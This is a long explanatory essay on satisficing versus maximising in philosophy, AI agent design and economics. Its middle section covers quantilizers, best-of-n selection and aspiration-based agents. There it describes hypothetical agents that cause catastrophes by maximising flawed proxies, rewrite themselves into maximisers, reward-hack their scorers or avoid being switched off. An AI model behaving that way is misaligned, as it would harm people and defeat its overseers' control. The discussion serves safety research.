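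Which stopping rule is better depends on what the buyer knows. Schmidtz suggests that people should satisfice when they know exactly what they want, and set a deadline when they know more about the options than about their own wishes. One philosopher told Schmidtz that he had listed the features he wanted in a house and resolved to buy the first one with 85 per cent of them. The first house he saw had 85 per cent, and he bought it.

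People can also combine a deadline with a standard for what is good enough, so they can stop early if they find something that meets the standard. Suppose a buyer has a month to look for a house and finds a good enough one on the second day. With only the deadline, they would keep looking for four more weeks.

Schmidtz also separates satisficing from moderation, which concerns how much a person wants rather than how they pursue it. Someone determined to be a millionaire by thirty may be a satisficer with an immoderate standard, while a person with modest wants may pursue them as efficiently as possible. This distinction gives him another account of Slote's examples, such as the woman who wants to be as good a lawyer as her mother but not as good as she could possibly be. Schmidtz replies that her modest goal may leave time for other things, be a step towards a higher goal, or be something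 she values in itself. In each case she has a reason for her choice beyond its being good enough.

### What each side has to concede

Michael Byron argues in *Satisficing and optimality* (1998) that satisficing is rational only as a means to some further goal. This fits the house buyer well. It also fits the office worker if the worker values moderation, but then the worker is pursuing that value rather than settling for less.

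Slote has to concede that "good enough" can't by itself justify taking the worse of two known options. He must either give a further reason, which makes the choice instrumental or a matter of preference, or claim that no reason is necessary. That last claim is consistent, but it protects the worker from criticism without showing what is rational about the choice.

His opponents have to make concessions too. They can't explain every refusal of a better option by a hidden preference for the worse one, because that would be as empty as explaining every stopping point by a hidden search cost. They also can't assume that the agent has worked out which standard serves its life best. In Schmidtz's own example, looking for the best brand of toothpaste is a waste of time, and so is looking for the best moment to stop looking.

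Schmidtz also accepts that there may be no best life to aim at. Someone torn between fighting for a cause and staying with a family that needs them may have no common measure by which to compare the two. They can still rule out courses that serve neither goal, and can see that choosing either is better than doing nothing for ever, just as drinking the EverBetter Wine at some point is better for its immortal owner than waiting for ever. Satisficing then still serves the person's life as a whole, even though that is no longer something they could maximise.

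### Satisficing because the goal may be wrong

Some designers of artificial agents want them to stop short of the maximum because they worry that the agent's utility function leaves out something people care about, a reason that doesn't appear in this debate. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out in her abstract in MIRI's *New paper* (2015) that an agent whose task is to win money on the stock market might cause a crash because its utility function doesn't count crashes. Such an agent's highest-scoring option may not be the best one, so Pettit's objection doesn't apply.

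In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) formalise this worry. In their model, a designer's true preferences assign each outcome a value between −1 and 1, and the agent maximises a proxy, a simpler function that contains only limited information about those preferences. They prove that under certain conditions a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed proxy tends to cause a catastrophe. Preventing this by improving the proxy would require an impractically large amount of information from the designer.

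An incompetent agent is safe under the same conditions. Marklund and colleagues give the example of a robot with an untrained neural network, which falls over and lies there. They also describe a coding agent that runs the software for an electricity grid. If it acts at random, it will probably not write a change that the operators accept. The danger comes from an agent that is very good at getting a high score. They also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount can give valuable results as well as prevent the catastrophe. The proof assumes that most extreme outcomes are bad for people, so whether it applies to a real system depends on how far that is true.

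### Why a threshold doesn't restrain an agent

Building a satisficer instead of a maximiser does not rule out extreme plans, because a satisficer accepts any plan that meets its standard. An agent that accepts any plan expected to produce at least nine paperclips will also accept a plan to turn the whole planet into paperclips. Simon's satisficer takes the first acceptable option it finds, so its safety depends on the order in which it considers its options.

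The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong took this further in his 2011 blog post *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, which considers a satisficer that can rewrite its own program. A maximiser generally achieves at least as much expected utility as a satisficer, so if any course of action would meet the satisficer's standard, becoming a maximiser would too. If the direct plan is complicated and the rewriting is simple, the rewriting may be the easiest acceptable plan to find.

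A commenter on the post gave an example in which only rewriting works. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips. She enters a game show, where she gets eight if she loses a coin toss. If she wins, she can take nine or refuse them and get ten.

| Sally's program after the toss | If she loses | If she wins | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisficer, which accepts the nine | 8 | 9 | 8.5 |
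| Maximiser, which holds out for ten | 8 | 10 | 9 |

Before the toss, Sally can meet her standard only by becoming a maximiser or by committing herself to refusing the nine. If she makes that commitment, she will still behave as a maximiser in this game.

Armstrong's title claims more than his argument supports. A satisficer that already has an acceptable plan has no reason to prefer rewriting itself. He shows only that its standard doesn't rule this out, which is bad enough for a designer worried about safety.

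Other commenters objected that Armstrong had defined satisficing badly. His agent accepts any option with a high enough expected number of paperclips, so it would accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ chance of making 10¹⁰¹ paperclips, which has an expected value of ten. They preferred an agent that places no value on paperclips beyond the ninth. That agent would reject the gamble, but Armstrong replied that it is already a maximiser whose utility function has an upper limit. He expects it to count its paperclips obsessively, because it can always become slightly more certain that it has nine.

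### Taylor's quantilizer

Taylor proposed the quantilizer, an agent that chooses at random among good options. It starts from a trusted distribution of acts, such as the probability that a human would do each one. It ranks the acts by expected utility and picks at random from the top fraction q, keeping their relative probabilities. With q = 0.1, it picks from the top tenth.

Let γ(a) be the probability of act a under the trusted distribution. The quantilizer picks a with probability at most γ(a)/q, because it discards the rest of the distribution and scales up what remains. If c(a) is the harm that a does, and harm is never negative, then

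expected harm ≤ (1/q) × (the sum of γ(a)c(a) over all acts).

A quantilizer's expected harm is at most 1/q times that of the trusted distribution, even if nobody knows which acts are harmful. For example, if one human act in a million would cause a disaster, the quantilizer's chance of causing one is at most 1/q in a million, even if the flawed utility function ranks the disastrous acts highest.

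| Agent | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Imitates the trusted distribution (q = 1) | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.1 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Quantilizer with q = 0.01 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Maximiser | Certain |

Taylor also proved that no other method with the same guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. *When to use quantilization* explains why. If no act may become more than 1/q times as likely as before, an agent maximises expected utility by giving the top-ranked acts as much probability as this limit allows and the other acts none, as a quantilizer does.

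This also gives a partial answer to Armstrong. Building a maximiser may be a very good way to reach a standard, but a quantilizer will hardly ever do it if people hardly ever would. This protection depends on the distribution, though, and one based on programmers might include many acts of building optimisers.

Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant, in *Embedded Agency* (2019), compare quantilizing to drawing an apple from a large heap with one rotten apple. They ask where a trusted distribution would come from and how to choose the acceptable level of risk. Lowering q seems to improve performance until the agent fails, possibly without warning. They add that a quantilizer has no special reason to preserve quantilization when it improves itself or builds new agents.

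The trade-off is hardest for tasks that people can't already do. If only one human plan in a million would cure a disease, a quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million to find such a plan reliably. Its expected harm could then be a million times that of a plan drawn at random from the human distribution.

Repeated choices also cause problems, as MIRI acknowledges. Suppose a disaster requires six steps, each of which a person would take one time in ten. A person would complete all six one time in a million. If the utility function ranks each of these steps highest, a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that chooses one step at a time will certainly take all six. If it chose among whole plans, the risk would again be at most ten times the human risk, but the designer would need a trusted distribution of whole plans.

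*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) includes quantilizers among the decision rules that tend to keep many outcomes within reach. Suppose there are four outcomes, and an agent can reach three of them only if it avoids being switched off. If every ranking of the four is equally likely, a maximiser avoids being switched off three times in four, and so does a quantilizer that starts from a uniform distribution. But nobody has reason to trust a uniform distribution. If a quantilizer with q = 0.5 instead starts from a trusted distribution in which agents accept being switched off 99 per cent of the time, it resists at most 2 per cent of the time.

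### Selecting less hard in current systems

AI developers already use a method with the same kind of guarantee. In best-of-n selection, a model generates n answers, a second program scores them, and the system uses the highest-scoring one. No answer is more than n times as likely as it would be from the model alone, so the expected harm is at most n times the model's own.

That limit offers little reassurance when the scoring program makes ordinary mistakes. If one candidate in a hundred gets a top score by error, the chance that at least one of 75 does is 1 − 0.99⁷⁵, or about 53 per cent.

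A softer method draws one of the candidates at random, with better odds for higher scores. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the designer then has to tune both the number of candidates and the strength of the preference for high scores. It proposes an alternative that has only one setting to tune and comes very close to the theoretically best balance between scoring high and staying near the original model.

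*Best-of-$N$ Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests soft selection on models that control robots from camera images and written instructions. With more candidates, selection increasingly favoured actions whose scores were too high. Selecting less hard reduces the damage from such errors without making the scores more accurate. The experiment compared four strengths of soft selection with ordinary best-of-n, using 75 candidates in each of 60 cases. The paper calls the benefit modest, and no single strength was best for both safety and task performance under every type of scoring error.

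### Agents that aim at a target

A different design gives the agent a target with an upper limit as well as a lower one. In the simplest form, which *Aspiration-based non-maximizing AI agent designs* describes, the agent tries to make the expected value of some quantity equal a given number. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer, Heitzig and colleagues, 2024) extends this to several quantities at once. For example, an agent told to buy ten apples or oranges in any mixture, for at most €1 each, can do so without combining fruit and money into one score.

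With one quantity, the agent first calculates the lowest and highest expected totals it could reach after each possible action. Suppose its aspiration is an expected total between 9 and 11. It picks any candidate action. If that action could lead to anything from 5 to 15, the agent can take it and keep the same aspiration. If the candidate, A, can lead only to totals from 4 to 8, the agent looks for an action with totals above the aspiration, such as B, which can lead to totals from 12 to 20. It sets an aspiration of 6 to 8 for A and 12 to 14 for B, then tosses a coin to choose between them, which keeps the average between 9 and 11. The agent repeats the procedure at the next step, using the aspiration it set for the chosen action.

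To find the highest total, this agent has to work out what a maximiser would do, so aiming lower saves it no thought. It uses an aspiration level as Simon proposed, but not for his reason, which was to save thought. Dima and colleagues show that the amount of calculation grows only in proportion to the number of possible transitions between situations, but this still limits the method to small worlds. They also assume that the agent has a correct model of its world and never returns to an earlier situation.

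The upper limit blocks Armstrong's simplest case, because a maximiser would overshoot the target. It doesn't block every extreme plan, since an agent with a target of 10 could still accept a 1 per cent chance of 1,000 and a 99 per cent chance of nothing. Dima and colleagues therefore suggest using the freedom to choose among candidates to prefer actions with less variable results. The agent could also prefer actions close to what people usually do, or avoid situations from which it could throw the world into disorder. Dima and colleagues advise against strictly minimising any of these measures, since that would bring back the optimisation they are trying to avoid.

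### Whether stopping short is only hill-climbing

An agent with a target stops when it reaches the target, whereas a hill-climber stops when no neighbouring option is better. This answers the objection that an agent that improves its position and then stops below the global maximum is just a hill-climber. In the row of eight options, with values 1, 3, 5, 4, 2, 6, 9 and 7, an agent that wants a value between 3 and 4 and starts at the left end stops at the 3, although the 5 is one step away. A satisficer with a standard of 6 does not stop at the 5, although it is a local maximum, and keeps looking until it finds the 6.

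An agent with a target result is maximising closeness to that target, but an agent with a target expected value can't be an expected utility maximiser. Suppose it wants an expected total of exactly 10. It accepts a fair gamble between 0 and 20 but rejects a certain 0 and a certain 20. An expected utility maximiser values the gamble at the average utility of its two outcomes, so if the gamble is as good as anything available, both outcomes must be too. This agent therefore breaks one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's consistency conditions. For the same reason, it needs to remember the gamble. If it lost and forgot the gamble, it would try to get back to 10.

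This kind of satisficing is therefore a true alternative to maximising expected utility for the agent, but it is instrumental for the designer, as Byron claims. The designer wants the best results by human standards and expects to get closer to them with an agent that doesn't maximise a flawed measure.

Later work in the same line has moved away from fixed targets. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) proposes that an AI system should softly maximise people's long-term power to pursue their own goals, whatever those are. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) sets out conditions for measuring that power. One is that goals nobody could reach shouldn't affect the total. Another is that reliability counts, so a person with a 90 per cent chance of reaching one goal and a 10 per cent chance of reaching another has more power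 than someone with a 50 per cent chance of each. Not everyone would agree with that ranking, but an agent that maximises the measure, even softly, will favour the first situation whenever it can.

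## How people and firms choose, and what satisficing costs them

Simon and the critics who factor in the costs of choosing agree that people often take the first option that is good enough, but they explain it differently. Economists and psychologists have tested which explanation fits and whether people and firms would do better with another method.

### Why final choices are not enough

A shopper who could have an item worth $5, $7 or $9 might take the $7 one for different reasons. A satisficer with a standard of $6 would take it if they saw it before the $9 item. So would a maximiser who found that looking at another item would cost more than it was likely to gain. Someone who examined all three items might also take it because they misjudged their values.

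In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) point out that final choices can't test the theory of satisficing unless the order of search stays the same. If three items all meet a satisficer's standard of $4, the satisficer could take any of them, depending on which came first.

A record of the search is more useful because it can test two predictions that Dean (2017) lists in *Testing the Satisficing Model Using Web Browsing Data*. A satisficer should choose the last option they examined, unless they examined them all, and whether they keep searching should depend on the value of the best option so far. A buyer who follows Stigler's plan and decides in advance to ask six sellers will often violate both predictions, but a maximiser with a reservation price will satisfy them. To tell that maximiser from a satisficer, a researcher has to change the cost of searching or the possible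 gain from it, and check whether the buyer's threshold changes as the maximiser's calculation requires.

### Watching people search

Caplin and colleagues asked students at New York University to choose between sums of money written out in words, such as "four plus eight minus three minus one". Each screen offered 10, 20 or 40 sums, with either three or seven operations in each. The students saw a graph of the distribution of values, which averaged about $4 and went up to $35. In the ordinary version of the task, 22 students made 657 choices without a time limit. They missed the best sum 38 per cent of the time and gave up $3.12 on average, or 17 per cent of the highest value on the screen. This overstates their loss because it ignores the effort they saved.

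In the main version, 76 students worked through 1,066 screens, with up to two minutes for each. They could change their selection at any time and were paid according to what they had selected at a random moment, so they had a reason to always select the best sum they had found so far. If students examine sums one at a time and keep the best, their selections should rise in value. For 68 of the 76, the selections did so more consistently than in 95 per cent of simulations of random clicking.

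For these 68 students, Caplin and colleagues estimated the value at which search stopped:

| Sums on the screen | Threshold with three operations | Threshold with seven operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

These thresholds correctly described between 78 and 90 per cent of the decisions to stop or continue, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Students who found a high value early stopped early, so they weren't just searching for a fixed time. Arithmetical mistakes can't explain the results either. If students had examined every sum and made mistakes of the size that best fits their choices, they would have missed the best of 40 long sums 44 per cent of the time, but they missed it 81 per cent of the time.

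The order of search also mattered, as it did for Simon's chooser. About half the students tended to work from the top of the screen to the bottom, and the further down the best sum was, the less likely they were to find it.

Caplin and colleagues then worked out what a maximiser would do if every look took the same effort. Both the maximiser and the students set lower thresholds when the sums were harder. But the students' thresholds rose with the number of sums, while the maximiser's stayed the same because the number of sums doesn't change the expected gain from one more look.

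The size of this discrepancy is easiest to see in the ordinary version, where the thresholds for short sums were $10.05 with 10 on the screen and $16.38 with 40. Ignoring the $35 limit, the expected gain from one more look at a threshold of r dollars is about

4 × e^(−r/4).

The lower threshold is therefore optimal if each look costs about 32 cents, and the higher one is optimal if each look costs about 7 cents. The sums were equally hard in both cases, so it is difficult to see why the cost of a look would fall by almost four-fifths.

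The main version allowed a second test, because further search became less likely to affect a student's pay as the two minutes passed. A maximiser would therefore lower the threshold during each round. Caplin and colleagues found no sign of this. A falling threshold conflicted with 32 per cent of the relevant comparisons between choices, and a fixed one with 24 per cent. A maximiser would also set lower thresholds in this version than in the ordinary one. The students did so on four of the six kinds of screen, but only two of these differences were statistically significant.

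Caplin and colleagues suggest that the students were using a rule of thumb from everyday life. Shoppers who don't know what is available have good reason to search longer when the list is long, and the students may have kept this habit even though they knew the distribution. The experiment can't show how much individuals differ, because it estimates a single threshold for each kind of screen. It also records only the sums students selected, not those they examined and rejected.

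### Learning where to stop

People can come much closer to the best rule if they repeat the same search. Goldstein, McAfee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning When to Stop Searching*, put a version of the secretary problem online. In each game, players faced 7 or 15 boxes of money, opened them one at a time, and won only if they stopped at the box with the most. They weren't told the distribution of amounts, but it stayed the same from game to game. In total, 6,537 people played 48,336 games.

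A player who knows the distribution does best with a threshold that falls as the boxes run out. With seven boxes, the player should stop at the first only if its amount is in the top 12 per cent of the distribution. At the sixth box, the player should stop if the amount is above the median and the highest so far. This rule wins 62 per cent of games with seven boxes and 60 per cent with 15.

Over their first ten games, players raised their winning rate by about 25 percentage points, to within 5 to 10 points of these limits. In the first game, they seemed to stop without paying much attention to the amounts. By the third, a separate threshold for each box described their behaviour best, and after four games the estimated thresholds in the seven-box version were close to optimal.

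That is much faster than the hundreds of searches someone would need to compare two thresholds by their average results. The players had better feedback, since the site showed them the contents of every box after each game. Even so, those who stopped too early and won by luck were at first more likely to stop early in the next game, but Goldstein and colleagues found that this effect had disappeared by the fifth game.

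The players were unpaid volunteers, many of whom probably came from a popular blog and a newsletter about behavioural economics. Opening a box took only a click, so the experiment doesn't show how people weigh the cost of search. The thresholds also come from pooling all the players in each game, so an average close to the optimum could include many people well above or below it. In 2006, Campbell and Lee found no learning in a similar task, though they had only 12 to 14 people in each condition and told them the distribution at the start.

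People also seem to weigh costs when they can't do the full calculation. Artinger and colleagues describe an experiment by the economist Xavier Gabaix and others in which people paid to uncover information about eight options with nine attributes each. The optimal order of search was too hard to compute. People behaved roughly as if they used one-step lookahead, asking only whether the next piece of information was worth its cost.

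### How used-car dealers set prices

Businesses have more at stake than students and more practice. In *How heuristic pricing shapes the aggregate market*, Artinger and Gigerenzer (2025) interviewed used-car dealers in Germany and tracked online prices for 15 months. Of 628 dealers, 97 per cent used a form of Simon's rule. They started with a high price, kept it for a fixed period, and then cut it, usually by a set amount, until the car sold.

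This rule explains what Artinger and Gigerenzer call the "cheap twin paradox". Suppose a dealer starts at €10,000 and takes off €500 every four weeks. A car that arrived eight weeks ago now costs €9,000, while an identical one that arrived today costs €10,000.

Starting with a high price and lowering it over time is consistent with maximising. The seller who calculated the best acceptance prices for a house over five days also lowered them each day. The price difference between the twin cars is better evidence that dealers follow a rule, because identical cars have the same prospects on the same day. A maximiser could justify the difference only if the older car's failure to sell revealed something about it, such as a fault that buyers had noticed.

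Dealers also adapt the rule to local conditions. Where there are more competitors and more people, they cut the price sooner. This makes sense, because a car that many buyers have seen and rejected is probably too expensive. The dealers may have learned this from experience or copied it from successful rivals, and the study doesn't show that they calculated it.

The prices across the whole market fit a standard economic model in which every dealer plays the best strategy against the others, but the model doesn't predict how a single dealer changes a price over time. An economist who looked only at the average and spread of prices could therefore wrongly conclude that dealers were optimising in this way.

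An earlier version of the study, *Heuristic Pricing in an Uncertain Market*, reports "first evidence" that the dealers' rule can earn more than the strategy in the economic model. But the model's strategy is best only if the other dealers use it too, and almost none do, so earning more than it does doesn't show that the dealers' rule is the best available.

### When a fixed target costs money

How much an agent loses by satisficing depends on what it could have predicted, as taxi drivers illustrate. In 1997, the economist Colin Camerer and others suggested that New York drivers stop work when they reach a daily income target. Suppose a driver with a target of €200 earns €40 an hour on a good day and €20 an hour on a bad one. The driver works 5 hours on the good day and 10 on the bad one, and earns €400 in total. Splitting the same 15 hours evenly between the two days would bring in €450.

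That loss arises only if high earnings in the morning predict high earnings in the afternoon. If each hour's earnings are unrelated to the last, the driver can't predict when extra work will pay better, and the target costs nothing on average. Artinger and colleagues describe a later study by the same three researchers, in which drivers' hourly earnings were barely predictable. A fixed target for either income or hours fitted most drivers' behaviour better than two models of utility maximisation did.

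Artinger and colleagues argue from such cases that satisficing does worse than maximising under risk, unless search is costly and the threshold is optimal, but that it can do better under uncertainty. If an agent knows every outcome and probability, it can calculate the best action, and a simpler rule can at best equal it. If the agent has to estimate these numbers from experience, errors in the estimates can lead the calculation to the wrong action. A simple rule that ignores most of the data avoids many of these errors.

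Statisticians divide the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

error = bias² + variance + noise.

Bias is how far the method's predictions are from the truth on average. Variance is how much they change from one sample of data to another, and noise is the part of the error that no method can remove.

Suppose the true average of some quantity is 10. One forecaster always predicts 8, which gives a squared error of 4. Another predicts the average of past observations, which has no bias, but each observation has a variance of 100. With n observations, the second forecaster's squared error is 100/n on average, which is 10 with ten observations, 4 with 25, and 1 with a hundred. The first forecaster does better with fewer than 25 observations and worse with more.

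Many marketing managers assume that a customer will buy again only if their last purchase was within a certain number of days. Markus Wübben and Florian von Wangenheim set out in 2008 to show that a statistical model was better, but in data from three industries, the managers' rule predicted new purchases at least as well. But when Özgür Şimşek and Marcus Buckmann compared simple rules with more complex methods on 63 datasets, the advantage of the simple rules disappeared as the amount of data grew.

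A rule that uses only one clue is sometimes no more biased than one that uses them all. Suppose a model scores four yes-or-no clues with weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1, adding a clue's weight for a yes and subtracting it for a no. The first clue always decides whether the total is positive or negative, because the other weights add up to only 7. A manager who looks only at that clue will make the same predictions as the model without estimating the other weights.

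Gigerenzer and others call a rule ecologically rational if it suits its environment, as measured by profit, accuracy or some other kind of success. Simple rules don't always meet this standard, since a rule that suits one environment may fail in another. Dekker and Remic (2018) argue in *Two types of ecological rationality* that economists use the term in two rival senses.

The argument from bias and variance covers fewer situations than the word "uncertainty" suggests. Artinger and colleagues use that word for situations like Savage's picnic, but they acknowledge that dividing error into bias and variance assumes that the data come from a stable population. The argument explains why simple rules do well when the numbers are unknown, which is closer to ambiguity, but it doesn't show that these rules cope well with surprises. Most of the tests also concern prediction, not choices between things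 that people value.

### Equal division against optimised portfolios

The best-known example of estimation error comes from investment. In 1952, Harry Markowitz showed how to find the portfolio with the highest expected return for a given level of risk. To use his method, an investor has to estimate each asset's expected return, how much that return varies, and how closely each pair of assets moves together. That comes to 350 numbers for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50. An investor who follows the 1/N rule, which puts an equal share of the money into each asset, does not need to estimate any of these numbers.

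*Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal, 2009) compared 1/N with 14 optimising models on seven sets of market data, testing each model on returns from after the period used to estimate it. None was consistently better than 1/N on return relative to risk, the guaranteed return an investor would accept in place of the portfolio's uncertain one, or the amount of trading required.

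A simple case shows how estimation error produces this result. Suppose 25 assets all have a true average return of 8 per cent a year, and each year's return typically differs from this by about 20 percentage points. After ten years, an asset's average return will typically still be about 20/√10 = 6.3 points away from 8 per cent. If the assets move independently, the highest of the 25 averages will be about 20 per cent a year, and the lowest will be negative. An optimiser that uses these averages puts too much money into assets that were merely lucky. Equal division is the better choice here, although the optimiser would choose correctly if its estimates were accurate.

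With enough data, the standard optimising model outperforms 1/N. Using figures typical of the US stock market, DeMiguel and colleagues calculated that it would need about 250 years of monthly returns to do so with 25 assets, and about 500 years with 50. Both the companies and the market would change in that time.

Supporters of optimisation replied that the estimates were at fault. Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington argued in 2010 that optimised portfolios do better than 1/N if the investor bases expected returns on longer histories or simple, plausible assumptions instead of a few recent years. In 2011, Jun Tu and Guofu Zhou combined 1/N with optimised portfolios and found that the mixtures usually beat 1/N.

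Mixing the two forecasters' predictions can help. With 25 observations, each forecaster has an average squared error of 4. If they average their predictions, the bias falls from 2 to 1 and the variance falls from 4 to 1, so the average squared error is 1² + 1 = 2. However, to choose the best mixture, the investor also has to estimate roughly how large the bias is.

1/N may also do less well than it seems. Hwang, Xu and In (2018), in *Naive versus optimal diversification*, found that equal division increases the risk of extreme losses, and they see its higher returns as compensation for that risk. If they are right, an investor who fears a crash more than ordinary ups and downs may reasonably prefer an optimised portfolio.

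This debate is less relevant to satisficing than people sometimes suppose. As Artinger and colleagues point out, 1/N isn't a satisficing rule, because it involves neither a search nor an aspiration level. Its success shows that optimising with poor estimates can do worse than not optimising. A satisficer whose standard comes from poor estimates could have the same problem.

### Managers on rugged landscapes

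Simulations can compare a satisficer directly with a hill-climber. In *Modeling managerial search behavior based on Simon's concept of satisficing*, Wall (2021) simulated a firm that makes 12 yes-or-no decisions. Four managers each control three of the decisions and try to improve their own department's results. They judge new options with some error and don't know what the others are about to change.

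The satisficing managers start with the options closest to the current arrangement. Their aspiration level is a minimum improvement based on their past improvements. They search more widely after a failure. Wall compared them with two kinds of hill-climber. Narrow climbers examine two small changes in each period, while broad climbers examine six of the seven possible changes to their three decisions. Both take the best option they examine if it seems better than the current one.

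Each figure in the table is the result of 2,500 simulated runs of 250 periods. Performance is a percentage of the global maximum.

| Managers | Final performance | Runs at the global maximum | Periods with a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Departments independent** | | | |
| Satisficers | 99.3 | 60.0% | 22.4% |
| Narrow hill-climbers | 95.1 | 15.3% | 12.3% |
| Broad hill-climbers | 99.6 | 66.6% | 20.6% |
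| **Departments affect each other** | | | |
| Satisficers | 85.5 | 9.8% | 59.8% |
| Narrow hill-climbers | 89.0 | 6.8% | 10.9% |
| Broad hill-climbers | 75.2 | 4.9% | 83.5% |

When the departments are independent, satisficers do almost as well as the broad climbers. When each decision also affects other departments, the narrow climbers have the best average result, but the satisficers are most likely to end at the global maximum, so which of the two strategies is better depends on which outcome the firm cares about more.

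Wall attributes the satisficers' lower average to how managers react to each other. When one manager's change worsens another's results, the second manager responds, and that disturbs the first. Managers who search more widely find more changes to make, so the firm seldom stabilises. The narrow climbers avoid much of this because they rarely find anything to change.

The satisficers differ from the narrow climbers in how widely they search as well as in when they stop, because they start by examining at most two options but soon allow themselves five or six. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate the effect of satisficing. The model also leaves out the resources used in searching, which are the main thing a satisficer might save. The simulated firm has no meetings or shared plans through which managers could coordinate. The simulation shows what could happen in such a firm but doesn't measure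 how often it happens in real ones.

### What the evidence settles between Simon and the cost-counting view

The experiments support the view, which both sides can accept, that people examine options one at a time and stop when one meets a threshold. They count against the stronger claim that people set the optimal threshold each time. The students in New York knew the distribution of values, yet they changed their thresholds when the number of options changed and kept them fixed when the value of further search fell. Simon's rule of thumb explains this better than an exact calculation of costs does.

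The cost-counting view better describes how people behave after practice. The players who opened boxes came close to the optimal thresholds within a few games, and car dealers adjust their waiting times in a sensible direction. People can learn to behave this way by adjusting a standard after each result, as Simon described, so his account of the process and the economists' account of the result can both be right.

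How much a satisficer loses depends on how good the alternative is. Someone who knows the odds can often do better by calculating, but someone with ten years of market data may do worse by calculating. These results offer little guidance on unfamiliar decisions such as choosing a career.

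## Whether local maxima can be raw material for a higher-level search

A hill-climber stops at a local maximum, but a higher-level search can start from there. Repeated climbs quickly reach many local maxima, which the higher-level search then compares, combines or varies. It can cross valleys that stop the hill-climber because it compares only the maxima and ignores the options between them.

The row of eight options shows how this works. Write f(x) for the value of option x and C(x) for the local maximum that a climber reaches from x. The lower process looks for a higher f, while the higher process looks for a higher

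F(x) = f(C(x)).

| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value, f | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 9 | 7 |
| Value after climbing, F | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The valley between the 5 and the 9 doesn't appear in the bottom row. Suppose a searcher on the 5 moves two places to the right, to the 2. The higher process climbs from there, reaches the 9 and keeps it. The searcher must be able to try an option, see where climbing leads, and go back if the result is worse, but it doesn't need to predict what lies beyond the valley.

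### Simon's watchmakers

Simon explained the value of intermediate results with a parable in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). Two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, make watches with 1,000 parts, and customers keep phoning them. When Tempus puts down an unfinished watch to answer the phone, it falls to pieces. Hora makes stable units of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger unit, and joins ten larger units into a watch. When he answers the phone, he loses only the unit he was working on.

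Suppose the chance of an interruption is 0.01 for each part added. Tempus completes a watch without interruption with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 43 times in a million attempts. Hora completes a unit with probability 0.99¹⁰, or about nine times in ten. Simon compared them by multiplying three ratios:

- Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each watch and Tempus only one, which gives 1/111.
- An interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts and Hora about 5, which gives 20.
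- Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each completed assembly.

The product is about 3,600, which Simon rounded to 4,000. Saltzer (1996), in *Suggestions for classroom discussion*, gives a corrected calculation. Let p be the chance of an interruption and S(k) the average number of steps needed to assemble k parts. Adding the last part takes 1/(1 − p) attempts on average, and the other k − 1 parts have to be in place before each one. So

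S(k) = (1 + S(k − 1)) / (1 − p), which gives S(k) = ((1 − p)⁻ᵏ − 1) / p.

Tempus needs 2,316,257 steps to make a watch and Hora needs 1,174, so Hora is about 1,973 times faster. Simon's figure is twice as high because he counted five parts for each of Hora's attempts. Nine in ten of those attempts succeed and use all ten parts.

The same formula gives the average number of steps for other chances of interruption and other sizes of unit:

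| Chance of interruption | No stable units | Ten units of 100 | Units of 10, as Hora makes them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,720 | 1,062 | 1,116 |
| 0.01 | 2,316,257 | 1,743 | 1,174 |
| 0.02 | About 30 billion | 3,281 | 1,243 |

Stable units matter little when interruptions are rare, but if interruptions are common, even a crude division into ten large units brings most of the benefit.

Simon warned readers not to take his number seriously, because the model's assumptions aren't realistic. He claimed more generally that the time a complex form takes to evolve depends on the number of stable intermediate forms, and said these need only be locally stable. A hill-climber at a local maximum has this kind of stability, because every small change makes things worse.

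The parable leaves out the difficulty of finding which parts belong together, because Hora already knows. Simon's example of a safe is closer to a search. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a burglar would have to try about 5 × 10¹⁹ combinations on average. If the lock is faulty and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the burglar can confirm one dial at a time, which takes about 50 tries per dial, or 500 in all.

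Few problems divide as neatly as the faulty lock, but Simon thought that many complex systems are nearly decomposable, with parts that affect each other strongly within a subsystem and only weakly across subsystems. He imagined a building with well-insulated rooms, each divided into cubicles by thin partitions. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those in the same room even out within hours, but the rooms take days to even out with each other. Each room settles almost independently in the short run, and in the long run is affected only by the other rooms' average temperatures. A searcher with a nearly decomposable problem can therefore settle each subsystem first and adjust the subsystems to each other later.

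### Jolting a local maximum

The simplest higher-level search is iterated local search, which has four steps:

1. Climb to a local maximum.
2. Jolt it by making a random change that is too large for the climber to reverse easily.
3. Climb again from the new position.
4. Keep the better of the two local maxima and return to step 2.

Whether a jolt helps depends on its size. In the row of eight, a jolt of one place from the 5 leads back to the 5, while a jolt of two places to the right leads to the 9. A very large jolt is no better than starting again at random, because it loses the progress made in the first climb.

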